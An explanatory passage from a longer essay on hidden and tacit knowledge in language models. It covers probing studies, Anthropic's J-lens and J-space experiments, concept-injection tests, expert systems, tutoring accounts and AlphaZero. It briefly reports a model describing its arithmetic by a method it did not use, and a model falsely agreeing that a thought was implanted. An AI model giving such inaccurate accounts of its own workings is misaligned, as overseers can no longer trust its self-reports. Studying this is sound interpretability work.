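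A probe may also succeed because it detects which questions are easy. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used activations at the end of a question, before any answer, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes fitted on a different model's activations did about as well as probes fitted on the model's own, except for one of three models on factual questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a question that was easy for one was usually easy for another. On the questions that only one of the two models got right, probes fitted on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

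That is some evidence that activations contain information about a particular model's memory, but these probes seem to have mostly detected how hard the questions were. *K* avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the difficulty is the same for each answer the probe scores.

### Whether other output methods would find the same knowledge

By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every score based on its output probabilities. But Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output-based scores, so a better one might have found the same knowledge without a probe. Villuri and colleagues give an example in which this happened.

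They had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judge 1,200 conclusions, half of which were valid. It answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, so the model seemed to have much more knowledge than its answers showed. But its output probabilities also contained most of this information. A language model calculates these probabilities from numbers called logits, one for each token. The "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "YES". The imaginary model that answered "No" about both "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" had the same problem in reverse.

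Villuri and colleagues corrected this by requiring a larger difference before they counted an answer as "YES". Changing this threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. They could set the threshold without labels by putting it at the median, because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. This method needed only the model's outputs, whereas Burns and colleagues had looked for truth without labels inside the model.

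The probe's advantage over the difference in logits was even smaller in larger models, falling from 0.076 in AUC for the smallest model to 0.008 for one with 8 billion weights. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output logits.

This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to the factual questions in *Inside-Out*. *K* depends only on how the answers are ranked, so moving a threshold can't change it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also beat their best output score, which was nearly the same as Villuri's. That score was the probability of "correct" when "incorrect" was the only alternative, and it rises exactly when the difference between the two logits does. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since everything needed to check a logical conclusion is in the prompt, whereas Gekhman's models had to recall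 a fact.

However, the comparison in *Inside-Out* favoured the probe because it was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the output scores used none. It would be fairer to combine the three output scores with weights fitted to the same labels, or to put worked examples in the prompt. Researchers could also let the model reason before it judges an answer. In Villuri's experiment, this raised the smallest model's accuracy to 90%, a larger improvement than moving the threshold produced.

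Any of these changes might reduce the 40% gap, while a better probe might increase it. Gekhman and colleagues needed only one internal score to make their case and didn't look for the best one. Their figure therefore estimates how far one probe outperformed three output scores, and the true amount of hidden knowledge could be larger or smaller.

Reassuringly, probes can also find little when a model probably has little knowledge to detect. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and had the smallest model check proposed final positions. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so a position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. With two or three moves, the probe reached an AUC of 0.70 and the difference in logits reached 0.59. With four to six moves, these fell to 0.58 and 0.54, probably because the model had failed to keep track of the ant.

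### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

It is especially hard to judge whether a model uses the hidden knowledge a probe detects, because by definition the model's outputs don't fully reflect that knowledge. When researchers use a probe to choose among 1,000 answers, they show that the information is useful to them, but the model might never use it.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the activations of the same model. One predicted the correct option, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about both the correct answer and the answer the model would give, which sometimes differed. According to Villuri and colleagues,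 the researchers then tried to realign the two by changing activations while the model was answering. If such an intervention makes the model choose correctly, later layers can use the information about the correct answer, even if they normally give it too little weight.

Interventions need controls too. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three checks, using a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. First, the direction should be sensitive to the bridge, so that activations lie far along it when the bridge comes up. They did so for descriptions in several languages and even for pictures. Second, the direction should be specific, because a direction for bridges in general would also be sensitive to this one. Third, it should have a causal effect. When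 researchers amplified the direction, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge and named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

The McDonald's answer shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the direction's usual role, because a strong push may have effects that ordinary activations never have. To test for hidden knowledge this way, a researcher would need to push Gemma's activations gently along the probe's direction and check that the model began to write "Volvo Buses" without becoming more likely to write any other company's name. Neither Gekhman's nor Villuri's team did such an experiment, so their probes show what information the activations contain but not how the model uses it.

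### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

The question of use is central to Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which requires a mechanism that produces the system's behaviour. Davies set out three conditions in 1990, and Budding illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin.

1. Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs represent something. "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" is about a tower, and "Paris" refers to a city.
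2. Causal systematicity: the processing follows the pattern in what the inputs mean, with a single mechanism for each fact.
3. Syntactic structure: all inputs of one kind share a property that makes the network process them with the same mechanism. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar. It refers to a physical feature of the input, such as a unit that is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

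Davies thought the kind of neural network he was discussing couldn't meet the third condition. Such a network may represent coffee by one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two inputs share no property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, so the second condition fails too.

Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. She argues that this similarity can take the place of an identical property, because it lets the model recognise related inputs and process them in the same way.

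Language models may meet Davies's original condition for single words. In many of them, a token starts out as the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and the attention layers add information from its context later. The weaker condition matters more when two inputs use different words for the same thing, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". But closeness can't be sufficient, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Tokyo Tower" are probably quite close as well, and a good model has to give different cities for them. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow the same path through a model, and cites interventions as indirect evidence. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

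The best evidence for that condition is still the experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They measured how often an edit carried over to other wordings of the same fact, and how often it left unrelated facts unchanged. A perfectly systematic model would score 100% on both. GPT-J, the early model that Budding discusses, scored high on both, but below 100%. Some edits may have missed the common mechanism, or the mechanisms for different facts may overlap, since a single unit in a network often serves several purposes.

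Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the knowledge is. The finding doesn't refute the idea of a common mechanism, because a model might store a fact across several layers or store it more than once. *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding's 2025 doctoral thesis, evaluates two intervention methods and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one identifies tacit knowledge.

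Because Budding requires a mechanism, she can also answer an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised against Chomsky. Quine asked how we can tell which of many sets of rules a speaker is following if all of them fit what she says. Observing more behaviour might not settle this, but in a network an intervention like Meng's could. Another objection is that a system may have such a mechanism without the concepts or beliefs that knowledge usually requires. Budding leaves that question open, so her argument supports calling the mechanism tacit knowledge only in Davies's technical sense.

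Hidden knowledge, as Gekhman defines it, needn't be tacit knowledge in this sense. The full definition of *K* averages over all wordings of a question, but the researchers used only one because using more would have taken too much compute. A model could therefore have a perfect *K* for the Volvo B58 and still fail if someone asked who manufactures the B58 bus. The probe also detects the same direction for buses, books and marriages. If the model uses that direction at all, it uses it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the fact about Volvo has to come from somewhere else. Researchers could look for the source of that fact by editing the model to treat another company as the bus's maker and checking whether the probe's ranking changes for every wording of the question.

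## Which of a model's internal contents it can report

A probe can find a fact in a model's activations even if no question would get the model to state it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for verbalizable representations, their term for internal contents that a model could express if the occasion arose. Similarly, someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head could report the 2 she is carrying, even if she doesn't mention it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

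### The Jacobian lens

If a researcher slightly changes an activation in a middle layer while a model reads a text, the change passes through the remaining layers. It alters the final layer's activations at the same token and, through the attention layers, at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the amount by which one number in the final activation changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them:

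*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at the chosen layer and token *t*, and *z*(*t′*) is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers all the texts and both positions, and each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation *h*, the researchers calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation *h* disposes the model to write, now or later. *J · h* estimates what *h* contributes, on average, to the final activations, and the function norm rescales the result. *W* is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the lens sorts the tokens by these numbers.

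For example, if *h* = (0.5, 1) and the rows of *J* are (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), then *J · h* = (1, 2). If *W* contains the row (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "ant" and (−1, 0) for "tax", the scores before any rescaling are 2, 1 and −1, so "spider" ranks first.

The averaging separates a content from its use in a particular text. Pushing an activation towards Spain might make "Madrid" more likely in a sentence about capitals and "paella" more likely in a recipe. Over many unrelated texts, such effects should largely cancel out and leave the word "Spain".

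Multiplying *W* by *J* gives one direction per token, which works like the *w* of a probe. Researchers can find these directions without labeled examples, and each is already matched to a word. The directions also reflect what activations cause, not just what they correlate with. But these are average effects, so researchers still have to intervene to check whether a piece of content matters in a particular case.

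They usually did this by swapping two contents. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions. For example, an activation that measured 3 along the first and 0.5 along the second would measure 0.5 and 3 after the swap, with everything else unchanged. With the coordinates swapped, the model answered "Rugby".

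### The J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation contains numbers, so some combination of J-lens directions can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define a layer's J-space as only those activations that one can build by adding at most *k* J-lens directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. They usually set *k* no higher than 25, because in the middle layers about 25 directions typically improved the fit more than random directions would. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

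The words in the J-lens are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. The results below concern the layers in between, where the words make sense.

### Knowing the length of a line

Some texts break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one, a model has to start a new line before a word runs past the edge, so it needs to keep track of how long the current line is. Gurnee and colleagues used 11 such passages and gave Sonnet 4.5 three tasks: to continue the text, to state the length of a line in characters, or to give the first letter of that number. They counted the positions in the prompt where a number ranked among the top three words in the J-lens. They also ran each task again after exchanging every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The results for one passage were as follows:

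| Task | Positions where numbers appeared | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

The swap should have turned 46 into 66, so it worked only approximately, but the answers clearly followed it. The other passages gave similar results, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. In the task about the first letter, the model never writes a number, so the numbers can't have appeared in the J-space just because the model was about to write one.

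While the model is continuing the text, its knowledge of the line's length is tacit only in the mildest sense. The model uses this knowledge to break the line without stating it, but can state it when asked. The same is true of what Ginet's woman at the door knows. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the research, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe this as the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible form.

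The unmoved line break is weaker evidence than it looks. We would expect the line break to stay where it was if the J-space contains no numbers to swap while the model continues the text. The absence of numbers is the finding that matters for this task.

It is also uncertain whether the model reports the same information it uses. For line breaks, it might keep only a rough measure of how full the line is, then convert this into a number or count again when asked. In a related test, the researchers told models to count silently. After a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty", which looks more like an estimate than a count. A researcher could test this by altering whatever the model uses to place line breaks and checking whether the length it states also changes.

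When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to keep track of the length, the share of top-ranked numbers that were exactly right ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how they phrased the instruction.

Knowledge of grammar behaves similarly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for adjectives appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the passage, and the model answered correctly. So it could name the category it had been following, though naming a category is a lesser ability than stating a rule of grammar.

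### Swapping Spanish for French

The line-break example doesn't show what happens when the J-space contains something the task doesn't need there. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. In separate tasks, the model had to continue a passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks.

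The researchers then replaced the language with another, such as Spanish with French, at the tokens of the question. Sonnet 4.5 now said the Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. Across the eight passages, the answers that depended on the language's identity followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

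The passage stayed in Spanish, so the model could have used it directly to answer every question. It evidently did so when it continued the text but not when it named the language. The intervention made the model's answer about the text differ from the knowledge that guides its writing. Normally the two agree because both correctly represent the language, so an answer can be right every time a researcher checks it and still not come from the representation that guides the behaviour.

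An instruction can change the J-lens readout while barely affecting probes that ignore the J-space, without intervening on the model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens ranking, but the output of a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, fitted to ignore the J-space, hardly changed. Across four experiments of this kind, including one on verb tense, the instruction shifted such probes by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas real examples shifted them by three to six. The reverse also happened when a sentence in the past tense strongly shifted the tense probe but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

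The researchers tested what the model could do without the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, after the removal, the model solved math word problems better when it could write down the steps than when it had to answer at once.

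Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is a way of stating what one knows, so the J-space doesn't hold everything a model can state. The J-space seems necessary mainly for holding content the model has worked out itself, so that it can report that content or reason from it.

### Why 7% of the variance isn't 7% of the knowledge

J-lens directions are found by their effect on words, so it is expected that they affect what a model writes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested representations found in another way. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder.

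The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance. The researchers repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item in a category and names it, swapping either the part of the two concepts' vectors inside the J-space or the part outside it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was then among the model's five most probable answers. Swaps inside the J-space succeeded on 59% of trials, and swaps outside it on 5%. When the researchers also stopped the outside part from putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers, the success rate of outside swaps fell to zero.

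Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation vary, not how much information they convey, so these figures don't mean that a model can report about 7% of what it knows. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first is 10 if the current word begins with a capital letter and −10 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. If both values of each number are equally common, the variances are 100 and 1, so the number for truth accounts for about 1% of the total. Yet each number conveys one bit, the answer to a yes/no question. Doubling the first number would cut the share for truth to 0.25% without changing what either conveys. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, likewise warns that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

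The remaining 93% could also contain some of the same knowledge in another form, along with many details about syntax and bookkeeping that nobody would ask about. The failure of a swap outside the J-space shows that this part contributes little to naming the concept, but it could still contain knowledge about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues scaled every change to the same size, which also complicates the comparison between 59% and 5%. Variance goes with the square of length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Scaling therefore strengthened it almost four times as much as it strengthened the remainder, so the experiment compares the two parts at equal strength rather than at their natural sizes. However, when the researchers implanted the two parts in another experiment, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several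 times the strength.

Some of the model's silent reasoning shows a similar split. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 questions of this type, the researchers used a probe to find the unspoken step, then swapped it for another. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from acting through the J-space.

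### Naming an implanted concept

In the earlier experiments on self-knowledge, the models could often have based their answers on the prompt or on general knowledge of AI. Researchers can rule this out by adding a concept that appears nowhere in the text to a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues adapted such a test from previous research on introspection. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" about a particular word, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model processed the question, they added a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", to its activations.

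The model named the implanted concept in a majority of trials across 100 different concepts. Adding the direction strongly affected its output only where the concept's name belonged in the reply, so it didn't simply make the model write "lightning" wherever it could. The J-space components of ordinary concept vectors worked nearly as well as the J-lens directions, which partly answers the worry that the researchers had merely implanted a tendency to say a word.

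The model's report comes several tokens after the implanted concept, so the attention layers have to carry the information forward. Each attention layer consists of several parts, called heads, that move information separately. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best relayed J-space contents, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads from those layers did not lower the rate. Martorell and Bianchi had found no strong evidence that models' ratings of their own states drew on earlier text in this way. The two results are compatible because the models, states and questions all differed.

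These reports are stronger evidence that a model can identify an implanted concept than that it can tell whether one was implanted. When the researchers implanted no concept but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the word it was most likely to name was "elephant". That word had already appeared high in the J-lens while the model was reading the question. The model would therefore have named something that was in its activations, while wrongly agreeing that someone had put it there. A test of detection has to let the model begin its own answer and count how often it reports a thought when none has been implanted.

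### How a model says it adds

Reporting a content is easier to explain than reporting the process that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 study from the same group at Anthropic in which a language model described adding two numbers by the method children learn at school, but had used a very different method.

The school method for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Someone could instead estimate that the sum is somewhere in the nineties and work out separately that it ends in 5. Nobody could tell from the answer alone which method she had used. If she then recited the school method, she would be describing how people generally add rather than how she did it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do the same when they explain their own choices.

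The J-lens can help explain why a model might report some parts of a calculation better than others. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. 21 reached the top of the J-lens first, then 42, then 49, in the order the calculation requires. The model therefore seems able to report the intermediate results, but this list of numbers doesn't show how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. Ericsson and Simon thought people's reports of their own thinking have a similar limit.

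In the addition study, too, observers examined the model's computations and described a method that the model had not described. One wrong answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have described it. Dehaene and Naccache themselves say that this kind of dissociation hasn't yet been documented well enough for the J-space. They compare it with visual illusions, which can affect what people say they see without affecting how they move their hands.

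### Comparison with the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, which inspired these experiments. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run without awareness. A few contents enter a shared workspace, where speech, reasoning and other processes can all use them, and to be conscious of something is to have it in that workspace. Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a close parallel to the workspace and call its discovery a landmark.

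Their commentary also led to new experiments while Gurnee and colleagues were revising the paper. One used sentences that hint at a country without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the J-lens direction for France from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name France when asked to. But when it was supposed to name a different country, it said France about five times as often as before. This suggests that the model uses the J-space to avoid a word as well as to say it.

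Dehaene and Naccache point out several differences between the model and people. Human working memory holds about three or four items, whereas about 25 J-lens directions can be active at once, though many of these stand for near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. The brain can also keep a content active by passing signals around in loops, while a transformer sends each token through its layers only once and has to write text to continue processing for longer.

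Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their results about which contents a model can report don't depend on the answer.

### What a list of words can miss

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, but many words consist of several tokens. In a story about a threat to expose an affair, the J-lens showed "black" where the relevant idea was "blackmail". The researchers partly solved this by having Claude write passages that stop just before a given word. They then used the model's average activation at that point to find a direction for the whole word. With this method, "blackmail" appeared.

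Numbers may pose a related problem for the J-lens. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in prompts that asked for facts about them, such as a country's capital. At ordinary strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries changed the answer as expected, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for words like "three" don't match how it represents those numbers. So a model may be able to report content even when the word for it is missing from the J-lens.

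A list of words also doesn't state a proposition. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that a dog bit a man, that a man bit a dog, or that neither bit the other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens can't show how the contents fit together, and that they can't interpret the words at some positions. To find out which proposition a model would assert, a researcher still has to ask it or use a method that produces sentences, such as a model trained to describe activations.

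Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The researchers confirmed the main results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as well as Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has published code and a demonstration that let others try the method on open models. *J-Space* reports a test on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" came first in the J-lens in layers 22 to 24, followed by words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws". An older method that leaves out *J* showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test reproduces the reading of a hidden step on one prompt, but not the swaps that showed models use what the J-lens reads.

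Neel Nanda, who leads research of this kind at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. This is encouraging because the J-space could have been peculiar to how Anthropic trains its models.

The definition also favours words. Gurnee and colleagues note that people can be aware of images and intended movements that have no short description, and suggest that a model able to produce pictures might develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. The J-lens would miss it. Like a witness who builds a likeness from photographs, a model might be able to express some contents only by drawing them or choosing a picture.

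## Having an observer state what the knower cannot

When someone can't put what she knows into words, an observer may be able to do it for her. The observer studies her decisions, or what happens inside her while she makes them, and writes a description that other people can test by following it. Even if the description works well, it may not describe what guides her, because different methods can lead to the same decisions.

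### Rules for diagnosing soybeans

Expert systems are programs that give advice as a specialist would, and their early builders usually got the rules by interviewing the specialist. Michalski and Chilausky (1999, first published in 1980) compared this with having a computer work out the rules from examples. Each rule linked certain features of a plant to one of 15 soybean diseases. A plant pathologist supplied one set of rules, and a program produced the other from descriptions of about 300 diseased plants with their diagnoses.

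Such a program looks for features that the plants with one disease share and the other plants lack. Suppose the plants with disease A had stem cankers and grew in wet weather. Those with disease B had cankers but grew in dry weather, and those with disease C grew in wet weather but had no cankers. A rule for A based only on cankers would wrongly include B, and one based only on wet weather would include C, so the program has to combine the two features.

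The program's rules ranked the right disease first for about 98% of several hundred other plants, compared with about 72% for the pathologist's rules. So his rules left out a good deal that helps diagnose these diseases. This doesn't show that he couldn't have stated it, since he might have corrected many of the rules if someone had shown him the plants they got wrong.

Some of the errors may not have been the pathologist's. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports an analysis by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the results for the pathologist's rules, even the simple ones. The public data differed from the data in the original study. Edwards also found that one of the pathologist's rules required unusually low rainfall for a root disease, although rainfall was unusually high in all ten public cases. She concluded that the inequality sign should point the other way. For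 a leaf disease, the pathologist's rule required normal or high rainfall, while the program's rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the program's rule, but another dataset from Michalski matched the pathologist's. Problems with two of the 15 rules probably explain only a small part of the gap of 26 percentage points, but nobody can check this without the original data.

The program also depended on people to choose which features to record, such as rainfall and the colour of the cankers, much as a witness depends on the compilers of a police file to choose which chins to include. The public version of the data has 35 features. If an expert goes by something that isn't among them, no program can put it into a rule.

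Experts can read such rules, which is an advantage. Michie, a British computer scientist who directed research at the Turing Institute, thought that an expert system had to be able to explain its reasons in terms a human expert could relate to. He put programs that decide well but can't do this in a different category, however useful they are. A soybean rule meets his requirement, but the 50,000 pages of weights from the face-recognition network don't. A pathologist who agrees with a rule may nevertheless have reached his diagnoses in some other way. A researcher could test this by showing him unusual plants for which the rule and his other likely methods give different diagnoses.

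### Describing how experts teach

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the observer. The study drew on 700 conversations from online maths tutoring for children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and has two replies to it, one from an inexperienced tutor and one from an expert. In one, a pupil said that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, had ten left. The novice wrote that it was a good try. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

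Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step account, in which the tutor works out what type of error the student made, picks a strategy, and identifies the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options. The strategies, for example, include asking a question, giving a hint and encouraging the student.

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write rival accounts of how expert maths teachers think, some after reading 320 of the conversations and others without seeing any. A typical account based on the conversations has eight steps, in which the tutor should start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, then explain the concept, ask questions, offer an example and encourage another attempt.

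They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave them one of the accounts or none, and had each reply to five mistakes. Everyone also saw three examples of experts' replies. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people.

| Account the novices received | Experts' lead over novices, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
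| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations | −0.09 |

The eight-step account closed the gap and did significantly better than the experts' own account. About four-fifths of its advantage came from caring, where it was ahead by 0.82 points. The two accounts didn't differ significantly in usefulness, where the averages imply a difference of about 0.2 points.

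Cho and colleagues take their findings as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the results are better evidence that the interviews produced an awkward guide. The experts' account lists encouragement among its options but doesn't tell a novice to begin with it. An expert tutor can surely say "start by praising the effort", so knowledge of this kind was at most unstated. About 60% of the replies from novices who had the eight steps opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% from those whose account GPT-4o had written without conversations.

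Other tests suggest that GPT-4o got something from the conversations, though not necessarily what the experts know. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, those based on general teaching tips from two college websites scored about the same overall as those based on accounts drawn from the conversations. The tips scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower for usefulness, so the accounts seem to contain something that suits maths. Yet replies based on the accounts also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. That may be good for pupils, but an accurate description of what guides experts should lead to replies like theirs.

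The scores are reasonably trustworthy. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) and moderately for usefulness (0.54). The main results also held when Cho and colleagues used newer models from another company, although a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote accounts that didn't help. None of these checks shows whether an account is true of the experts. A researcher could test that by checking how well each account predicts which of two good replies an expert would choose.

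The eight steps also leave out much of what made the expert's reply about the cookies good. They include offering an example or analogy, but not choosing cookies that one can draw and then erase. A novice who follows the steps still has to find a good example, just as Ryle's stupid chess player still had to see which maxim fitted the position.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

The tutors and the pathologist used concepts that their observers already had. The chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it may use concepts that people don't have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

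AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and recorded the network's activations for the positions in both. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, such that

*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

at each step. Here *z⁺* is the activation for a position in the preferred continuation, and *z⁻* is the activation for the position at the same step in the worse one. For example, if *v* = (2, 0, −1), *z⁺* = (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and *z⁻* = (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Like a probe, *v* is a direction, but nobody has to label the positions with a concept first. AlphaZero's own preference takes the place of the labels. For plans that avoid something instead of bringing it about, the inequality points the other way.

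This method produces many directions, including some that fit only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a pupil. They trained it on positions that fitted a direction and tested it on others that fitted the same direction. The pupil improved faster on the test positions than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also required that the pupil mostly disagree with the full program about the best moves before training, which removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. Finally, they dropped directions that they could reproduce as well from activations on human games as from activations on AlphaZero's games.

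Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
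| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few puzzles, differences in difficulty could account for some of the changes. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. When the pupil was a program, they controlled for this well by training other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have provided the same control here.

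Nobody named or explained the concepts to the grandmasters, and the method doesn't produce a written description. They were therefore taught only through examples, as when a cyclist shows a pupil how to brake "like this". Polanyi's botany teacher also pointed at a specimen and left the pupil to work out which features mattered, but she could recognise the plant herself.

Much of what the grandmasters saw can be put into words one position at a time. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural developing move of a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, so that Black would attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and some moves later White can sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. A chess player can understand and check this explanation.

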